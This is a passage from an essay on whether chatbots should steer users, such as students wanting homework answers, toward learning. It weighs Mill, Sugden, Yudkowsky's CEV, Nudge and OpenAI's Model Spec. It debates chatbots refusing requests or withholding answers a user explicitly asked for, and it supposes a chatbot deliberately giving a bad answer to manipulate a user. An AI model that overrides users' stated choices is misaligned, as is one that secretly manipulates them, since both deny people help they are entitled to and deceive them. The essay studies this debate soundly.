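John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument against forcing people to improve. Mill held that society may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Others may still argue with them, plead with them or try to persuade them. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. If Mill was right, a chatbot that always steered Ben towards studying might make it harder for him to develop the self-control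 he wishes he had.

One of Mill's examples resembles the story of Fred and the boxes. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may grab him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Ana is also acting on a mistake, but there is plenty of time to tell her about the exam.

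Refusing to write an assignment is not force, though. Cara can still write it herself, and a human tutor who refused to write it for her would not be violating her liberty. Cheating may also harm classmates who compete with her for jobs, which gives a chatbot a reason to refuse besides improving Cara. Mill's argument will apply more strongly if people come to rely on AI for most of what they do, because a refusal will then leave them with fewer alternatives.

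The economist Robert Sugden, who also criticised the idea of a true preference beneath people's mistakes, objects to pushing for a different reason. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should try to give people more opportunities to get whatever they want, even if their wants are inconsistent. On this view, Ben can regard wanting hints on Sunday and the answer on Thursday as his own choices, so the chatbot should offer him both and not treat Sunday's choice as his real preference. Sugden would also reject the calculation about the 100 students, because none of them has asked anyone to add up their gains and losses.

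Sugden's view is weaker when more opportunity now means less later. If Ben never learns statistics, he can't take a job that requires it. A defender could reply that Ben should decide which opportunities to keep, but he may make that decision one assignment at a time without noticing.

Someone also has to decide what counts as improvement. According to MacAskill, a handful of AI companies currently choose the character of these systems, and only a few people at each are primarily responsible for it. These people have probably done well by studying and may overrate it. The surveys suggest that most people have other priorities, so an AI that pushed users towards statistics might be following its designers' ideals rather than the users' own. Companies also have their own interests. Yeager told Weldon she thinks OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens partly to reduce its liability and pass some responsibility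 to parents.

Yudkowsky proposed CEV, but he thinks a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition further than the friend would readily agree to. He thinks this because people are bad at predicting what others would want, and because evolution has given them a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". He wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested.

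Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to an extremely powerful AI. He imagines a genie that tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants the wish when Fred orders it to stop arguing. He considers this morally not very different from shooting Fred. Current chatbots are more like the human friend than the genie in that they know people only from a few messages and can't inspect their minds. Letting Ben copy an assignment is also far less harmful than killing him. Both differences favour applying the rule for friends to a homework request.

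### Might humanity require some minds to grow?

Yudkowsky also imagines much stronger pressure. He suggests that humanity might keep infants on course to become adults by defining a range of acceptable minds and requiring any mind outside that range to develop until it was inside. A six-year-old, for example, would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next.

He suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose this, not that programmers should impose it as a rule. He also considers that future people might instead condemn him for even risking the free will of infants. But he thinks that leaving infants to become something other than human would be "following philosophy off a cliff".

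Few people would object to requiring infants to grow up, but the power to require this could also be used to set a higher standard and force adults who lacked curiosity or kindness to change. Cara could not avoid such a requirement by switching to another chatbot. Yudkowsky would require wide agreement before CEV makes anything happen, which would make the higher standard harder to impose, but he would also let humanity rewrite that rule.

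### Why push at all?

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that someone has to choose how to present people's options. A cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and customers will eat more of whatever is easiest to reach. Since any order affects what they eat, Thaler and Sunstein think the manager may as well choose one that leaves customers better off by their own judgement. They call this a nudge and insist that people be able to avoid it easily.

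A chatbot's developer faces a similar choice. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for code without saying whether they want an explanation. The model could explain the code in detail or just supply it, and many users will accept whatever they get. So even a developer who makes answers without explanation the default is influencing people.

This argument is most convincing when the request is vague. Customers looking at a row of dishes haven't asked for any of them, but a student who types "just the answer" has said what they want, so giving them the answer isn't arbitrary in the way the order of the dishes is. A developer whose AI replies with hints has to defend ignoring the student's choice, not just setting a default.

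Children are the clearest exception to the case against pushing. Mill excluded them from his principle and thought the state should require parents to have them educated. Yudkowsky also says that society makes an exception for parents and children, though he calls such exceptions dangerous. A 13-year-old who refuses algebra knows little about the jobs this may rule out. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) similarly defends separate rules for teenagers on the grounds that they have different developmental needs.

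Some children may also come to like the help. An American high-school student named Annie told Weldon that the tutoring mode was useful for Spanish, which nobody in her family speaks. It started with basic verbs to find out what she knew, and its encouraging tone made her less afraid of mistakes. Her main complaint was that in long conversations it stopped teaching her the way she had asked. But Annie was glad of the help, so her experience doesn't show what happens when a chatbot pushes a teenager who only wants the answer.

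Not every kind of pressure on a child is justified. Some of the British teenagers who had to stay at school an extra year seem to have gained little from it, and a poor AI tutor could waste a child's time in the same way. Parents and teachers can notice that a child is exhausted or already understands the lesson, which a chatbot may miss. Involving parents worked in the Californian tutoring trial, so software that informs a parent may sometimes be better than software that pushes the child itself.

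### Where do the two sides agree?

Both sides would tell Ana about the exam. Mill allows people to warn and persuade, Thaler and Sunstein favour better information, and OpenAI lets its models push back politely. If she still wants the assignment after hearing the warning, both sides would let her decide.

Most would also let Ben restrict himself in advance if he asks, since the restriction is his own choice. They would disagree about whether he should be able to cancel it on Thursday. Sugden would presumably want him to have that option, even though it weakens the restriction.

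Neither side wants the chatbot to steer people secretly. Thaler and Sunstein say governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public, and OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing their own agenda by manipulating users. A chatbot that deliberately gave Ben a bad answer to make him work harder would break both rules.

The main dispute is over adults who have neither asked for a push nor refused one. Thaler and Sunstein would probably let the chatbot offer them hints first, while Sugden would want hints and answers to be equally easy to get. If switching takes one click, people who know what they want can easily get it under either design, so the choice of design matters mainly for people who accept whatever comes first.

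Neither design would help Cara much, because she will click past the hints. To make her study, the chatbot would have to withhold the answer, and so would every other chatbot.
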